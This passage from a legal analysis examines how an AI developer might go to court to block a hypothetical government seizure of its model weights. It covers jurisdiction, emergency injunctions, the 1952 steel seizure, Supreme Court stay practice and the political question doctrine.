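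A company that misses the deadline to challenge an order may still be able to contest it if the government later sues to enforce it. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a case about unwanted faxes, involved a statute that sends challenges to certain agency orders to the courts of appeals within 60 days. The Supreme Court held that a district court hearing a later enforcement case can decide for itself whether the agency interpreted the law correctly, unless Congress has expressly ruled this out. The government would argue that Congress did so in section 1327, and it would probably be right. *McLaughlin* would help a developer more under a statute that limits review less explicitly. Even then, the developer would have to disobey the order and wait for the government to sue.

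### Clauses that forbid courts to interfere

Unlike an exclusive-review clause, which limits a company to one court, an anti-injunction clause limits the relief any court can grant it. Under the Recovery Act's clause, 12 U.S.C. 4617(f), "no court may take any action to restrain or affect" the housing agency's work as conservator. The shareholders in *Collins* lost their statutory claim because of this clause.

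The clause does not protect the agency when it exceeds its powers, and the shareholders argued that the agency had done so by draining the companies it was supposed to rescue. But the Recovery Act allows the agency, as conservator, to put its own interests, and therefore the public's, ahead of the companies'. The Supreme Court held that the agency could reasonably have thought the payments would keep the mortgage market stable, and declined to decide whether they were a good business decision. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional*, all nine justices agreed that the clause barred this claim. The shareholders won their constitutional argument about the director, but the Court, ruling almost nine years after the agency signed the payment agreement, refused to treat the agreement as void.

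Congress has not passed a conservatorship law for AI developers. If it passed one with this clause, a developer would gain little by arguing that the conservator was using the developer's weights unwisely. The developer would have to show that the conservator had exceeded its powers, or challenge the law itself. The Recovery Act also gives a company 30 days to ask a district court to remove the conservator. If a new law set a similar deadline, the old directors would have to sue within it, because the conservator would not sue to remove itself.

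### Claims that are really about money

The government might also argue that the developer's claim is for money and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. Under the Tucker Act, that court hears most contract and compensation claims against the United States for more than $10,000. It can award damages, but it generally cannot order officials to return property. If a district judge accepted the argument while officials were copying the weights, the developer would in effect lose its chance to stop them.

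Government lawyers used this argument successfully in 2025. In *Department of Education v. California*, a district judge had ordered the department to keep paying cancelled teacher-training grants. The Supreme Court suspended the order by five votes to four, reasoning that the judge probably had no power under the APA to enforce what amounted to a contractual obligation to pay. Four months later, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Court split a case about cancelled research grants between two courts. Challenges to the cancellations had to go to the Court of Federal Claims, but the district court could still rule on the agency guidance that had led to them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on both points.

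These were interim orders about unpaid grants, and a developer suing to get its weights back would not be asking for money. Truman's lawyers also argued that the steel companies should seek compensation later. The *Youngstown* Court rejected that argument, partly because earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for an unlawful seizure.

*Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982) is closer to a dispute over model weights. Megapulse made radio navigation equipment and sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing technical data that the company regarded as its own. The government called this a contract dispute because Megapulse had worked under federal contracts. The D.C. Circuit let the case stay in district court because Megapulse relied on its property rights and wanted no money. A developer could make the same argument about its weights. The government's argument would be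 stronger if officials claimed the weights under a Pentagon contract, so the developer's lawyers should base the suit on ownership and on the statutes the officials violated.

### Filing under each route

The table assumes that officials cite only one kind of authority. If they add a FASCSA exclusion, the company must also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. In every case, the company has six years to claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims.

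| Route | Likely plaintiff | Court | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order without a statute | The company, or its dismissed directors | District court | Six years |
| Order under an emergency or defence production statute | The company | District court | Six years |
| Order over foreign-linked ownership | The company and the foreign investor | D.C. Circuit for challenges under section 721 | None stated in section 721 |
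| Act of Congress naming the company | The company, and shareholders if the act takes their existing shares | District court, unless the act names another | As the act provides, otherwise six years |

The six-year limits matter little in practice, because the company needs a court order before officials copy the weights. The 60-day limit is a greater risk, because a company focused on a district court case could miss the deadline for a FASCSA petition. A court without jurisdiction can transfer a case to the right court and preserve the original filing date, but that helps only with claims the company filed on time, and the transfer can take days or longer.

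A developer that has sued to recover its weights would usually have to finish that case before claiming compensation, and the six-year limit would keep running in the meantime. Under 28 U.S.C. 1500, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim if the plaintiff already has a case pending in another court on substantially the same facts. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011) even though the plaintiff wanted different remedies from the two courts.

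Lawyers filing in a hurry could easily make the mistake of naming the company as the only plaintiff. Managers appointed by the government could then drop the case within days, because a plaintiff can usually end its own case with a short notice, without the judge's permission, until the government files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. The lawyers should add a plaintiff whom those managers do not control, such as a dismissed director, a trustee or a shareholder with a constitutional claim. Courts generally let a case continue if at least one plaintiff has standing to seek the order requested.

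## Stopping the seizure in the first days

Once a developer has chosen its plaintiffs and its court, it would ask the judge for a temporary restraining order (TRO), and then a preliminary injunction to replace it. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both. A judge can grant a TRO without hearing the government, but only if a sworn statement shows that irreparable harm will happen before officials can respond. The company's lawyer must also certify what they did to notify the government, or why notice should not be required. A TRO granted this way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by up to another 14. A preliminary injunction always requires notice to the government.

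Judges can move quickly. In March 2025, a judge in Washington issued a temporary restraining order on a Saturday morning, hours after five Venezuelan detainees sued to stop their deportation. The steel companies failed to get one in 1952, and their case is the best available guide to how the first weeks of a seizure might go.

### The steel seizure, day by day

According to the government's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952), the companies' lawyers reached a judge on the night of the seizure, but he would not act until the government had some notice. The lawyers gave notice the next morning, and Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused a temporary restraining order after an 11 a.m. hearing. When Sawyer announced that he would soon change wages and working conditions, the companies pressed for a preliminary injunction, according to their own *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1952).

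| Date in 1952 | What happened | Who held the mills |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Truman orders the seizure in the evening | Sawyer, from that night |
| April 9 | Holtzoff refuses a TRO | Sawyer |
| April 24–25 | Judge David Pine hears the request for a preliminary injunction | Sawyer |
| April 29 | Pine rules the seizure illegal, and the union strikes | Sawyer, as Pine had not yet signed an order |
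| April 30 | Pine signs the injunctions, and the court of appeals stays them by five votes to four | Sawyer, although the companies were briefly entitled to the mills |
| May 1 | The court of appeals refuses, again by five to four, to freeze employment terms | Sawyer |
| May 2 | Both sides petition the Supreme Court | Sawyer |
| May 3 | The Supreme Court takes the case, keeps the injunctions on hold and freezes employment terms | Sawyer |
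| May 12–13 | The Supreme Court hears argument | Sawyer |
| June 2 | The Supreme Court affirms Pine's ruling | The companies are entitled to the mills again |

The cover of the Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952) confirms the dates of the petitions and of the Court's decision to take the case. Sawyer held the mills for 55 days, although no court ever found the seizure lawful. The government also benefited from delay. Pine noted that it opposed an early hearing on the merits. Truman (1952) responded to the stay by sending the companies telegrams that said the government could keep running their mills and asked them to restore full production.

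The companies' most useful success before June was the freeze on employment terms. They had argued that higher wages and a changed bargaining position would be impossible to reverse. The government's lawyer had promised to leave the terms alone, but only until he filed his petition with the Supreme Court. The Court's order of May 3 in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) let Sawyer keep the mills for the time being but barred him from changing the terms unless the companies and the union agreed.

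### How long it takes to copy the weights

In the Friday-evening case, if the weights took up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) and officials could copy them at 10 gigabits a second, the copy would take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Both figures are hypothetical. The company's lawyers would probably need longer to find the duty judge, who handles emergencies outside office hours. At that speed, if officials had started copying at midnight on the night of the steel seizure, they could have made 24 copies before Holtzoff's hearing began.

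The copying time depends on the speed of the connection. At 100 gigabits a second, the copy would take less than three minutes. If the company had capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits a second, it would take about 44 hours, which is most of the weekend. But officials who control the data centre could lift the cap or remove the drives.

A developer that fears a seizure should therefore prepare its court papers in advance. The most important is a sworn statement from its head of security explaining how quickly someone could copy the weights and why nobody could reliably confirm that every copy had been deleted. The lawyers should also call the Justice Department on their way to the judge, because the first judge in 1952 declined to act without notice to the government. Officials who are already in the building will learn little from the call.

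### What to request first

The first request should be a short order forbidding officials to copy, move or use the weights until the judge can hold a hearing. A judge asked to rule overnight is more likely to sign one paragraph that keeps things as they are than an order returning the data centres. Under Rule 65, such an order binds the officials who are sued, their staff, and anyone who knows of it and acts together with them, which would include a contractor doing the copying.

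If officials already have a copy of the model's weights, the company should ask the judge to forbid them to run it, duplicate it or give it to anyone else, including a rival developer. The case would still be worth pursuing at that point. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the tax authorities had already obtained copies of disputed tapes, but the Supreme Court held that the appeal was not moot because a court could still order the government to return or destroy the copies. Return or destruction is only a partial remedy, especially for weights, because officials may have learned what they needed by running the model.

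The judge could also put the copy in neutral custody. For example, officials could encrypt it and give the key to a court-appointed expert, who would release the key only on the judge's instructions. The expert would hold evidence for the court, unlike a receiver appointed at the government's request to run the company. The judge could borrow this idea from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets a judge seize stolen trade secrets and keep them in the court's custody. Congress wrote that procedure with private thieves in mind, and the company probably could not use the act itself against federal officials.

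The company should also ask for an order preserving all access and network logs, including the government's. This would barely burden officials, so they would have difficulty opposing it, and without the logs the company may never learn how many copies exist. A sworn report from the officials would help too. In Anthropic's case, the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the government 11 days to describe and certify its compliance, but a developer trying to trace copies of its weights would need the report within a day.

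If an agency head issued the seizure order, the judge can also postpone its effective date under section 705 of the APA, as Lin did with the Pentagon's measures. Officials would then have no order in force. The judge could not use section 705 directly against an order from the president, because the APA does not cover the president.

A judge may also refuse a request because it is too narrow. United States Steel asked Pine only to freeze employment terms, while the other companies asked for their mills back. Pine refused to freeze the terms, because an order that merely regulated the seizure would imply that the seizure might be valid. He invited the company to return to its original, broader request. A developer should therefore argue that the whole seizure is unlawful, and ask for the ban on copying as immediate protection while the judge considers that claim.

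### Applying the four-factor test

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Judges generally apply the same test to a temporary restraining order (TRO), with less evidence and less time.

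**Likely success.** The company needs at least one argument that a judge can assess over a weekend without secret evidence. A good candidate is that no law allows officials to take model weights, since a judge can assess that mostly by reading statutes. If officials cite no statute, the company is likely to win under *Youngstown*. If they cite IEEPA, they can point to the 12% foreign stake, and the company would have to explain why a minority holding does not bring all its property under the statute. If an act of Congress authorizes the seizure, the company would have only constitutional claims.

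A California developer would face a somewhat easier test for an injunction. The Ninth Circuit still allows one when the plaintiff raises serious questions about the merits and the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour, provided that the plaintiff also shows that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm and that an injunction is in the public interest.

**Irreparable harm.** *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely, not just possible. An order demanding the weights would normally meet that requirement, because officials would have announced what they were about to do. The steel companies similarly argued, among other things, that Sawyer might misuse their trade secrets, but that danger was fairly remote because their existing managers stayed in charge. An AI developer would be harmed as soon as officials copied its weights.

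The government would answer that a secret shared with the government is still a secret, and that officials could keep the weights on classified systems. That argument is reasonable if officials only want to run the model themselves, but much weaker if they want to give the weights to another developer. The company's lawyers should therefore ask at the first hearing who will have access.

The company would also argue that a constitutional violation is irreparable harm in itself. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this argument for Anthropic's speech and due process claims. A developer whose main complaint is that the president exceeded his powers should not rely on it, at least in Washington, because the D.C. Circuit declined in *John Doe Company v. CFPB* (2017) to treat an alleged separation of powers violation as irreparable harm by itself.

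**Balance of hardships.** Wrongly refusing the order would permanently end the company's exclusive control of its most valuable asset, while wrongly granting it would deny officials access to a model for a few days. That comparison favours the company unless those few days matter, as officials who cite an imminent cyberattack will argue. The company could respond by offering to run the model for the government on the company's servers, under supervision, until the hearing. The government would then have to explain why it needs a copy as well as access. Anthropic benefited from a similar feature of Lin's injunctions, which left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

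A developer with a strong legal argument could still lose on the public interest. In *Winter*, environmental groups said that the Navy should have studied the effects of its sonar on marine mammals before training off California. According to the Supreme Court's syllabus, the Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The district court restricted the exercises, but the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. According to Morath's *A Mild Winter*, the Court held that the public interest in a well-trained Navy outweighed the alleged injury to the animals.

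*Winter* concerned how the Navy used its own ships, whereas a takeover would involve someone else's property. Even so, a judge would probably give great weight to sworn statements from senior defence officials. Truman's lawyers filed many such statements in 1952. The head of the National Production Authority, for instance, estimated that a single week without steel could delay the production of engines and turbines by a month. The companies did not dispute the statements, and the five appeals judges who granted the stay relied on them (Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues, 1952, *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co.*).

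Pine had the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. He was willing to assume that a strike would be disastrous, but pointed out that the government had not yet tried the procedure Congress had created for such strikes, and that Congress could pass a new law if that procedure failed. He also thought that accepting unlimited presidential power would harm the public more than the strike would. The argument that the government had lawful alternatives is safer for a developer, because a judge can accept it without playing down the emergency. The company should list the lawful steps officials could have taken instead, such as a priority order under the DPA or a request to Congress.

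### Whether compensation is enough

The government's best argument against an injunction is that it can pay for the weights later, and harm is not irreparable if money would fully compensate the company. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Court of Federal Claims can award it.

*Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) supports this argument, although property owners usually regard it as a victory. A Pennsylvania township had required Rose Mary Knick to let the public visit a graveyard on her farm. The Supreme Court allowed her to take her compensation claim straight to federal court, but it also said that courts ordinarily have no reason to stop a taking when the owner can obtain compensation afterwards.

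An older case is closer to the facts of a takeover. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker tried to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using and disclosing data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which would help a developer claim payment for its weights. But the Court refused an injunction because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

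The developer can reply that both cases assume the law authorises the taking. *Monsanto* states the rule for takings "duly authorized by law", and Congress had passed a statute governing the agency's use of the data. A developer seized without authority would argue instead that officials had no right to take its property at all. If the judge agrees, paying for the weights would not make the seizure lawful.

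This was also the companies' answer in 1952. They cited *Hooe v. United States* (1910), which held that when an officer takes property without authority from Congress, the taking is not an act of the government. On that view, the government owes nothing for an illegal seizure. When Pine asked whether the compensation argument assumed the seizure was legal, the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, said it did. The companies added that they could not recover from Sawyer personally either, because he could never pay hundreds of millions of dollars.

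The appeals judges who granted the stay nevertheless accepted the government's assurance that it would pay. They relied on *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), in which a mine owner had won compensation for a wartime seizure, although nobody in that case had disputed the seizure's legality. The Supreme Court was more cautious in June because it had doubts about compensation and the companies' losses were difficult to measure.

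The right to compensation is less doubtful today. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), landlords sought compensation for a pandemic ban on evictions that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had probably lacked the power to impose. The government argued that an unauthorised order could not be a taking, but the Federal Circuit let the claim proceed because the agency had been trying in good faith to carry out a statute. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably claim compensation if officials misread the DPA or IEEPA, and the government could argue that a court should therefore refuse an injunction.

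The strength of the compensation argument therefore depends on the legal basis for the seizure. The argument is weakest when no statute authorizes the seizure, because both *Youngstown* and *Hooe* then favour the company. It is stronger when the government can cite a plausible statute, and stronger still when an act of Congress transfers the weights and promises payment. In that last case, the company would need a separate constitutional objection, such as that the act is a bill of attainder.

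At the first hearing, the company's lawyers should ask whether the government will pay in full even if the judge finds the seizure unlawful. A refusal would badly damage the government's argument that compensation makes an injunction unnecessary. A promise would help the government resist an injunction but would also commit it to paying for something very hard to value. A court could add up what the model cost to train, but would struggle to price the lead over competitors that the company might lose.

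The lawyers should also avoid basing the case on copyright. If the government infringes a copyright, 28 U.S.C. 1498 limits the owner to suing for money in the Court of Federal Claims. A developer that described the seizure as unauthorised copying of a protected work could therefore lose its chance of an injunction.

### The bond and the reach of the order

Rule 65 requires a plaintiff to provide security, usually a bond, to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The judge decides the amount. In March, Lin set it at $100 because her order did not require the government to buy anything. She gave Anthropic until April 6 to pay, so the injunction did not have to wait for the money. A developer should ask for the same arrangement, because it may be unable to get a large bond on a Friday night.

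The government would probably ask for a much larger bond in a takeover case. In March 2025, President Trump instructed agencies to seek security from parties requesting injunctions against the government. Officials might also argue that no bond could cover the cost of a successful cyberattack. The appeals judges used a version of this argument in 1952, quoting an earlier Supreme Court ruling that a court may withhold an injunction when a bond cannot make up for the harm to the public. A wealthy developer could reasonably offer a large bond, since the amount would still be small compared with the value of its weights. The bond also normally limits what the developer would owe if it later lost.

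*Trump v. CASA* (2025) would matter less to a single developer than its reputation suggests. The injunctions in that case protected people across the country from the president's order restricting birthright citizenship, whether or not they had sued. The Supreme Court held that federal courts probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions, and that they can give plaintiffs complete relief but no more.

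A seized developer needs protection only for its own property, but complete relief could require a broad order because officials might obtain the same weights from a cloud company that hosts them. The judge could forbid officials from doing so, even though this would also benefit the cloud company, which did not sue. *CASA* limits whom an injunction protects, but it does not prevent a judge from binding every agency involved in the seizure.

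The company would still need evidence about each agency. In August, Lin rejected Anthropic's claims against agencies that had done nothing to carry out the president's directive. A developer's first filing should therefore name every agency likely to receive a copy of the weights and explain why each is likely to receive one.

*CASA* would matter more if the Friday order covered several developers. One developer's injunction would not protect the others, so each would have to sue or join the first case that weekend. The steel companies did much the same long before *CASA*. They filed ten complaints in Washington, and Inland Steel brought its own case in Indiana.

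## Stays on appeal and the Supreme Court's emergency docket

If the developer wins an injunction, the government will probably ask for a stay within hours. It must normally ask the judge who issued the injunction first, then the court of appeals. If both refuse, the solicitor general, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, can apply to the justice responsible for that circuit. That justice usually refers major applications to the full Court. The Court decides these requests on its emergency docket, also called the interim or shadow docket, after short briefing and usually without oral argument.

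A TRO can also go through this process, even though parties generally cannot appeal one. In *Department of Education v. California*, the 2025 case about teacher-training grants, the Supreme Court treated a TRO as appealable because it worked much like a preliminary injunction.

The Court took an average of 21 days to decide the Trump administration's applications in the 2024–25 term, according to SCOTUSblog's *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Davis). While an application is pending, a single justice can suspend the injunction with an "administrative" stay, meant to give the Court time to think. Chief Justice John Roberts did this on August 21, 2026, in a one-sentence order that let the government keep building a ballroom at the White House. Vladeck (2026) objected in *245. Irreparable Harm, “Administrative” Stays, and the White House Ballroom* that the justices have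 never published criteria for these stays and that a short pause in construction causes no irreparable harm.

Even a short administrative stay could give officials time to copy the weights, so the developer's lawyers should ask each court to keep the ban on copying in force even if it suspends the rest of the injunction.

### What the government has to show

The test for a stay comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), in which a Cameroonian man sought to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation order. The Supreme Court told judges to consider four factors close to those in *Winter*: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties, and where the public interest lies. The first two matter most. In the Supreme Court, the applicant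 must also show that the justices would probably agree to hear the case.

When the government opposes a stay, harm to the other side and the public interest merge, according to FindLaw's summary of *Nken*. When the government is the applicant, its own harm overlaps with the public interest, so the same sworn statement about a cyberattack can support it on two of the four factors, while the company's losses count on only one.

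The government can also show irreparable harm more easily than a private applicant can. In an immigration case, Sauer (2026) cited *Trump v. CASA* in *Application to Stay the Judgment Issued by the United States District Court* to argue that the government suffers irreparable harm when a court exceeds the authority Congress gave it. On that view, if the government is likely to succeed in arguing that a court exceeded its authority, it has also shown irreparable harm. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) argues that the Court has quietly weakened the test by granting stays where the only apparent harm was delay to a policy.

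The government's claim of harm would be strongest if Congress had passed a law naming the company, because the Court has long treated an injunction against a statute as an injury to the government, and weakest if the president had cited no statute. If the case had to start in an appeals court, there might be no injunction to suspend, and the company would have to seek a stay of the government's action and meet the *Nken* test. Anthropic sought such a stay in the D.C. Circuit and failed to meet the test.

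### From the border wall to 2025

The federal government asked the Supreme Court for emergency relief only eight times between 2001 and January 2017, by the Brennan Center's count. The first Trump administration asked 41 times in four years, starting with its travel ban, and the Biden administration asked 19 times.

*Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019) is the most useful early example for a takeover. That February, President Trump declared a national emergency after Congress approved only part of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. The Pentagon then moved $2.5 billion towards the wall under a budget law that allowed transfers for unforeseen military needs, rather than under the emergency declaration. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued with a coalition of border communities, and a California judge blocked the spending.

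On July 26, the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the judge's order. In a single paragraph, the majority gave only one of its reasons, that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue over the Pentagon's compliance with the transfer law. Justice Stephen Breyer proposed letting the government sign its contracts before the money expired in September, but not start building.

A year later, after the appeals court had found the transfers unlawful, the Court refused to lift the stay, again by five to four. Breyer feared that the stay would in effect be a final judgment, and it largely was. Contractors built long stretches of wall before President Biden halted the work in January 2021, and the Court never decided whether the spending was legal.

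A developer suing over its own property would have a much clearer right to be in court than the Sierra Club did. It could also propose a compromise like Breyer's, letting officials inspect and supervise the data centres during the appeal but not copy anything.

Emergency requests became far more frequent in 2025. In *Trump v. Wilcox* that May, the Court let the president keep two dismissed members of independent employment agencies out of office while they sued. The majority thought the government would suffer more from a dismissed officer exercising executive power than a wrongly dismissed officer would from temporarily losing the job. In July, in *McMahon v. New York*, the Court let the Department of Education dismiss about 1,378 employees, without giving reasons. Both orders concerned the government's own staff, so a developer would argue that the comparison of harms in *Wilcox* does not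 extend to private property.

### How often the government wins

Published success rates for the second Trump administration run from 50% to 90%, largely because the people counting have counted different things.

| Count | Period | What it covers | Government success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | October 2024 to October 2025 | 21 administration applications with clear outcomes | 19 (90%) |
| Ballotpedia | January to October 1, 2025 | 23 decided administration applications | 19 granted in full (83%) |
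| Bloomberg Law | January 20, 2025 to January 20, 2026 | 27 orders in cases against the administration, whoever applied | 21 (78%) |
| Brennan Center | March 2025 to March 2026 | More than 30 administration applications | 80% |
| Supreme Court Report | Twelve months to October 2026 | 12 rulings on federal applications | 6 (50%) |

Davis started with 55 substantive applications, not counting death penalty cases and refiled requests. The administration filed 27 of them. The 90% figure leaves out six of those 27, mostly because the Court had put off a decision until after oral argument. According to Davis's case list, one of the two denials was Trump's personal request, before he took office, to stop his sentencing in New York. The list also marks *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* as a government win, although Vladeck, in *Bonus 157*, says the Court mostly ruled against Trump in that case.

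Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration’s requests* (2025) gives a lower figure because it counts only full grants. With two partial grants added, the government got at least part of what it requested in 21 of 23 cases, or 91%, almost the same as Davis's result.

Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) also reports a total of 27, but it counts orders rather than applications, and some of those orders answered requests from the administration's opponents. It excludes cases in which the Court delayed its decision. Richard Re, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg Law that such a delay is a form of defeat for the government because the lower court's ruling stays in force. If the two delayed cases the article names count as defeats, the administration's success rate falls to 21 of 29, or 72%.

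The record since then is less complete. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted 21 grants across all applicants in the 2025–26 term, down from 31 the term before, although the full Court ruled on nearly as many applications as in the previous term. The 50% figure for federal applications may be too low. It comes from Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, an automated count that shows fewer government wins for 2024–25 than Davis's case list.

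The government also files applications less often than it did in 2025. It filed 32 that year and its 41st on September 28, 2026, according to Walker (2026) in *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush*. That is about nine in the first nine months of 2026.

### Applications the government lost

The government's most important defeat was *Trump v. Illinois*. In October 2025, President Trump took control of National Guard troops to protect immigration officers and federal buildings around Chicago. He relied on a statute that allows this when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. A district judge blocked the deployment, and the government asked the Supreme Court for a stay on October 17. The Court requested extra briefing on the meaning of "regular forces" and refused the stay on December 23, with Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissenting.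 The deployment remained blocked for the 67 days the application was pending.

The majority thought the phrase probably meant the regular military, not civilian officers as the government had argued. On that reading, the president could claim that the military was unable to enforce the law in Illinois only if he had legal authority to use it for that purpose, and the government had not identified any such authority. A developer could likewise challenge an order under the DPA or IEEPA by identifying a condition in the statute that officials had not met. Judges could accept this argument without doubting the president's account of the danger.

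*A.A.R.P. v. Trump* is a closer analogy to a dispute over model weights. On Friday, April 18, 2025, lawyers for Venezuelan detainees in Texas told the Supreme Court that the government was about to deport them under a wartime statute. Shortly after midnight, the Court ordered the government not to remove them. It extended that protection in May, over two dissents, noting the government's statement in another case that it could not bring back a man it had deported by mistake. A developer could similarly argue that the copying of its weights could not be undone. The case shows that the justices will act overnight to prevent irreversible harm, though they may well feel less urgency about a company's property than about people facing a foreign prison.

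The government has had other losses. In March 2025 the Court refused to lift an order requiring it to pay about $2 billion in foreign aid. *Supreme Court Weighs in on DOJ Emergency Fight Over CA Mail Ballots* (Van Laar, 2026) reports that on November 2, 2026, the Court denied an emergency request to sequester California mail ballots. The Court also ruled against the president's emergency tariffs, but after full argument and not on the emergency docket.

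### Why the government usually wins

One explanation is that the conservative majority favours this president. Davis's *What the emergency docket actually looks like* found that the Court granted 46% of applications from all parties during Trump's first term, 31% under Biden, and 67% in the first months of Trump's second term. The Court was unanimous in only 9% of the administration's cases in 2024–25.

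The administration explains this by saying that lower courts keep exceeding their powers. Some later rulings support this. The Court twice suspended orders protecting Venezuelans' temporary immigration status, and in *Mullin v. Doe* (2026) it held, after full consideration, that courts cannot review non-constitutional challenges to decisions about that status. But Vladeck points out that many of the judges who ruled against Trump were Republican appointees, so partisan hostility cannot explain all the injunctions.

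The solicitor general also chooses cases carefully. Vladeck noted in June 2025 that the Justice Department had not sought emergency relief in most of the cases where lower courts had blocked Trump's policies. The government likewise appealed the California injunction protecting Anthropic without asking for an emergency stay.

All three explanations are probably partly right, but the government's choice of cases matters most to a developer trying to estimate its chances. A success rate of 80% or 90% describes applications that government lawyers thought they could win. If the government lost control of a frontier model in a lower court, it would almost certainly file even with a weak argument. The published rates therefore probably overstate its chances in a takeover not based on a statute. They may be a fairer guide if officials relied on a plausible reading of the DPA.

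### How far a stay binds other judges

The Supreme Court said in *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025) that its interim orders, such as stays, are not conclusive on the merits but should inform how judges use their discretion in similar cases. A judge had reinstated three dismissed consumer safety commissioners despite the order in *Wilcox*, and the Court suspended the reinstatement. A month later, in the medical research grants case, Gorsuch, joined by Kavanaugh, wrote that lower court judges are never free to defy the Court's decisions.

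An order without reasons is hard to follow. In *Noem v. Perdomo*, a case about immigration stops in Los Angeles, Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained that nobody could tell whether the majority had acted on standing, the merits or the scope of the injunction. Officials may also read too much into an unexplained order. The Brennan Center reports that after the one in *McMahon*, the education secretary announced that the Court had confirmed the president's "ultimate authority" over the dismissals. Kavanaugh has defended brevity, arguing that a written opinion could lock the Court into a view it formed in a hurry.

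Suppose officials seized two developers under the same order, and the Supreme Court suspended an injunction the first had won, without explanation. A judge hearing the second case would probably feel obliged to refuse an injunction, or to grant one and suspend it. To avoid that, the second company would have to show a real difference between the cases, such as having no foreign investors when the government relied on IEEPA.

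### A company already in government hands

If the Court grants a stay, the lawsuit continues but officials keep control, possibly for years. The ballroom case shows that a later victory might then be worth little. On August 31, 2026, five justices let construction continue because they thought the preservation group that sued probably lacked standing. They expressly did not decide whether the project was legal, and Roberts and the three liberal justices thought it was probably illegal. Roll Call's *Supreme Court rules ballroom construction can continue* (2026) noted that much of the building could be finished before the case ends.

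The government can also cite the time a policy has been in effect under a stay as a reason to grant another stay. In the Venezuelan case, Sauer told the Court in November 2026 that the government's policy had been in effect for 19 months and was now the status quo. He said that reversing it would cause severe disruption, partly because officials had detained thousands of people in the meantime. A government that had run a developer's models on military systems for that long could make the same argument against giving them up.

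The company should therefore ask the Court to attach conditions to any stay, such as barring officials from giving the weights to a competitor or retraining the model. It should also ask for a prompt full hearing. When the Court granted a stay in a deportation case on September 29, 2026, it also agreed to hear the case itself and set argument for December 9.

The developer's lawyers should be wary if the government promises that it can undo a takeover later. In *Nken*, the Court reasoned that deportation is not always irreparable, partly because the government had said that it helped people return if they won their cases. In 2012 the government admitted to the Court that it had no consistent practice of doing so. A promise to delete every copy of the weights could be just as unreliable.

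## The political question doctrine

Government lawyers may argue that no court can hear a challenge to a takeover. Under the political question doctrine, the Constitution leaves some disputes to Congress or the president, and a court must dismiss a suit that would require it to settle one, however strong the plaintiff's case. The D.C. Circuit treats the doctrine as a limit on jurisdiction, so the government can raise it at any stage, including the first hearing on a temporary restraining order. A dismissal would end any injunction the developer had won.

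The usual test comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), in which Tennessee voters complained that the state had not redrawn its legislative districts for about 60 years. The Supreme Court let them sue, and it listed six signs of a political question:

1. The Constitution's text assigns the issue to Congress or the president.
2. Courts have no workable legal standard for deciding it.
3. A court would first have to make a policy choice that does not belong to judges.
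4. A court could not decide it without showing a lack of respect for another branch.
5. There is an unusual need to accept a political decision that another branch has already made.
6. Different branches might embarrass the country by giving conflicting answers.

Any one of the six signs of a political question is enough for a court to dismiss a case, according to the D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States* (2010). After a seizure on national security grounds, government lawyers could make some argument that nearly all six were present. But the Supreme Court has rarely dismissed a case as a political question. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, counted only two examples in the 50 years before *El-Shifa*. One concerned the Senate's trial of an impeached judge and the other the training of the Ohio National Guard. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019),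 the Court held that claims of partisan gerrymandering are also political questions.

The U.S. Supreme Court described the doctrine more narrowly in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012). Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to follow it because successive presidents had declined to take a position on who governs the city. Menachem Zivotofsky was born there in 2002, and his parents sued on his behalf. The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought it required them to decide Jerusalem's political status.

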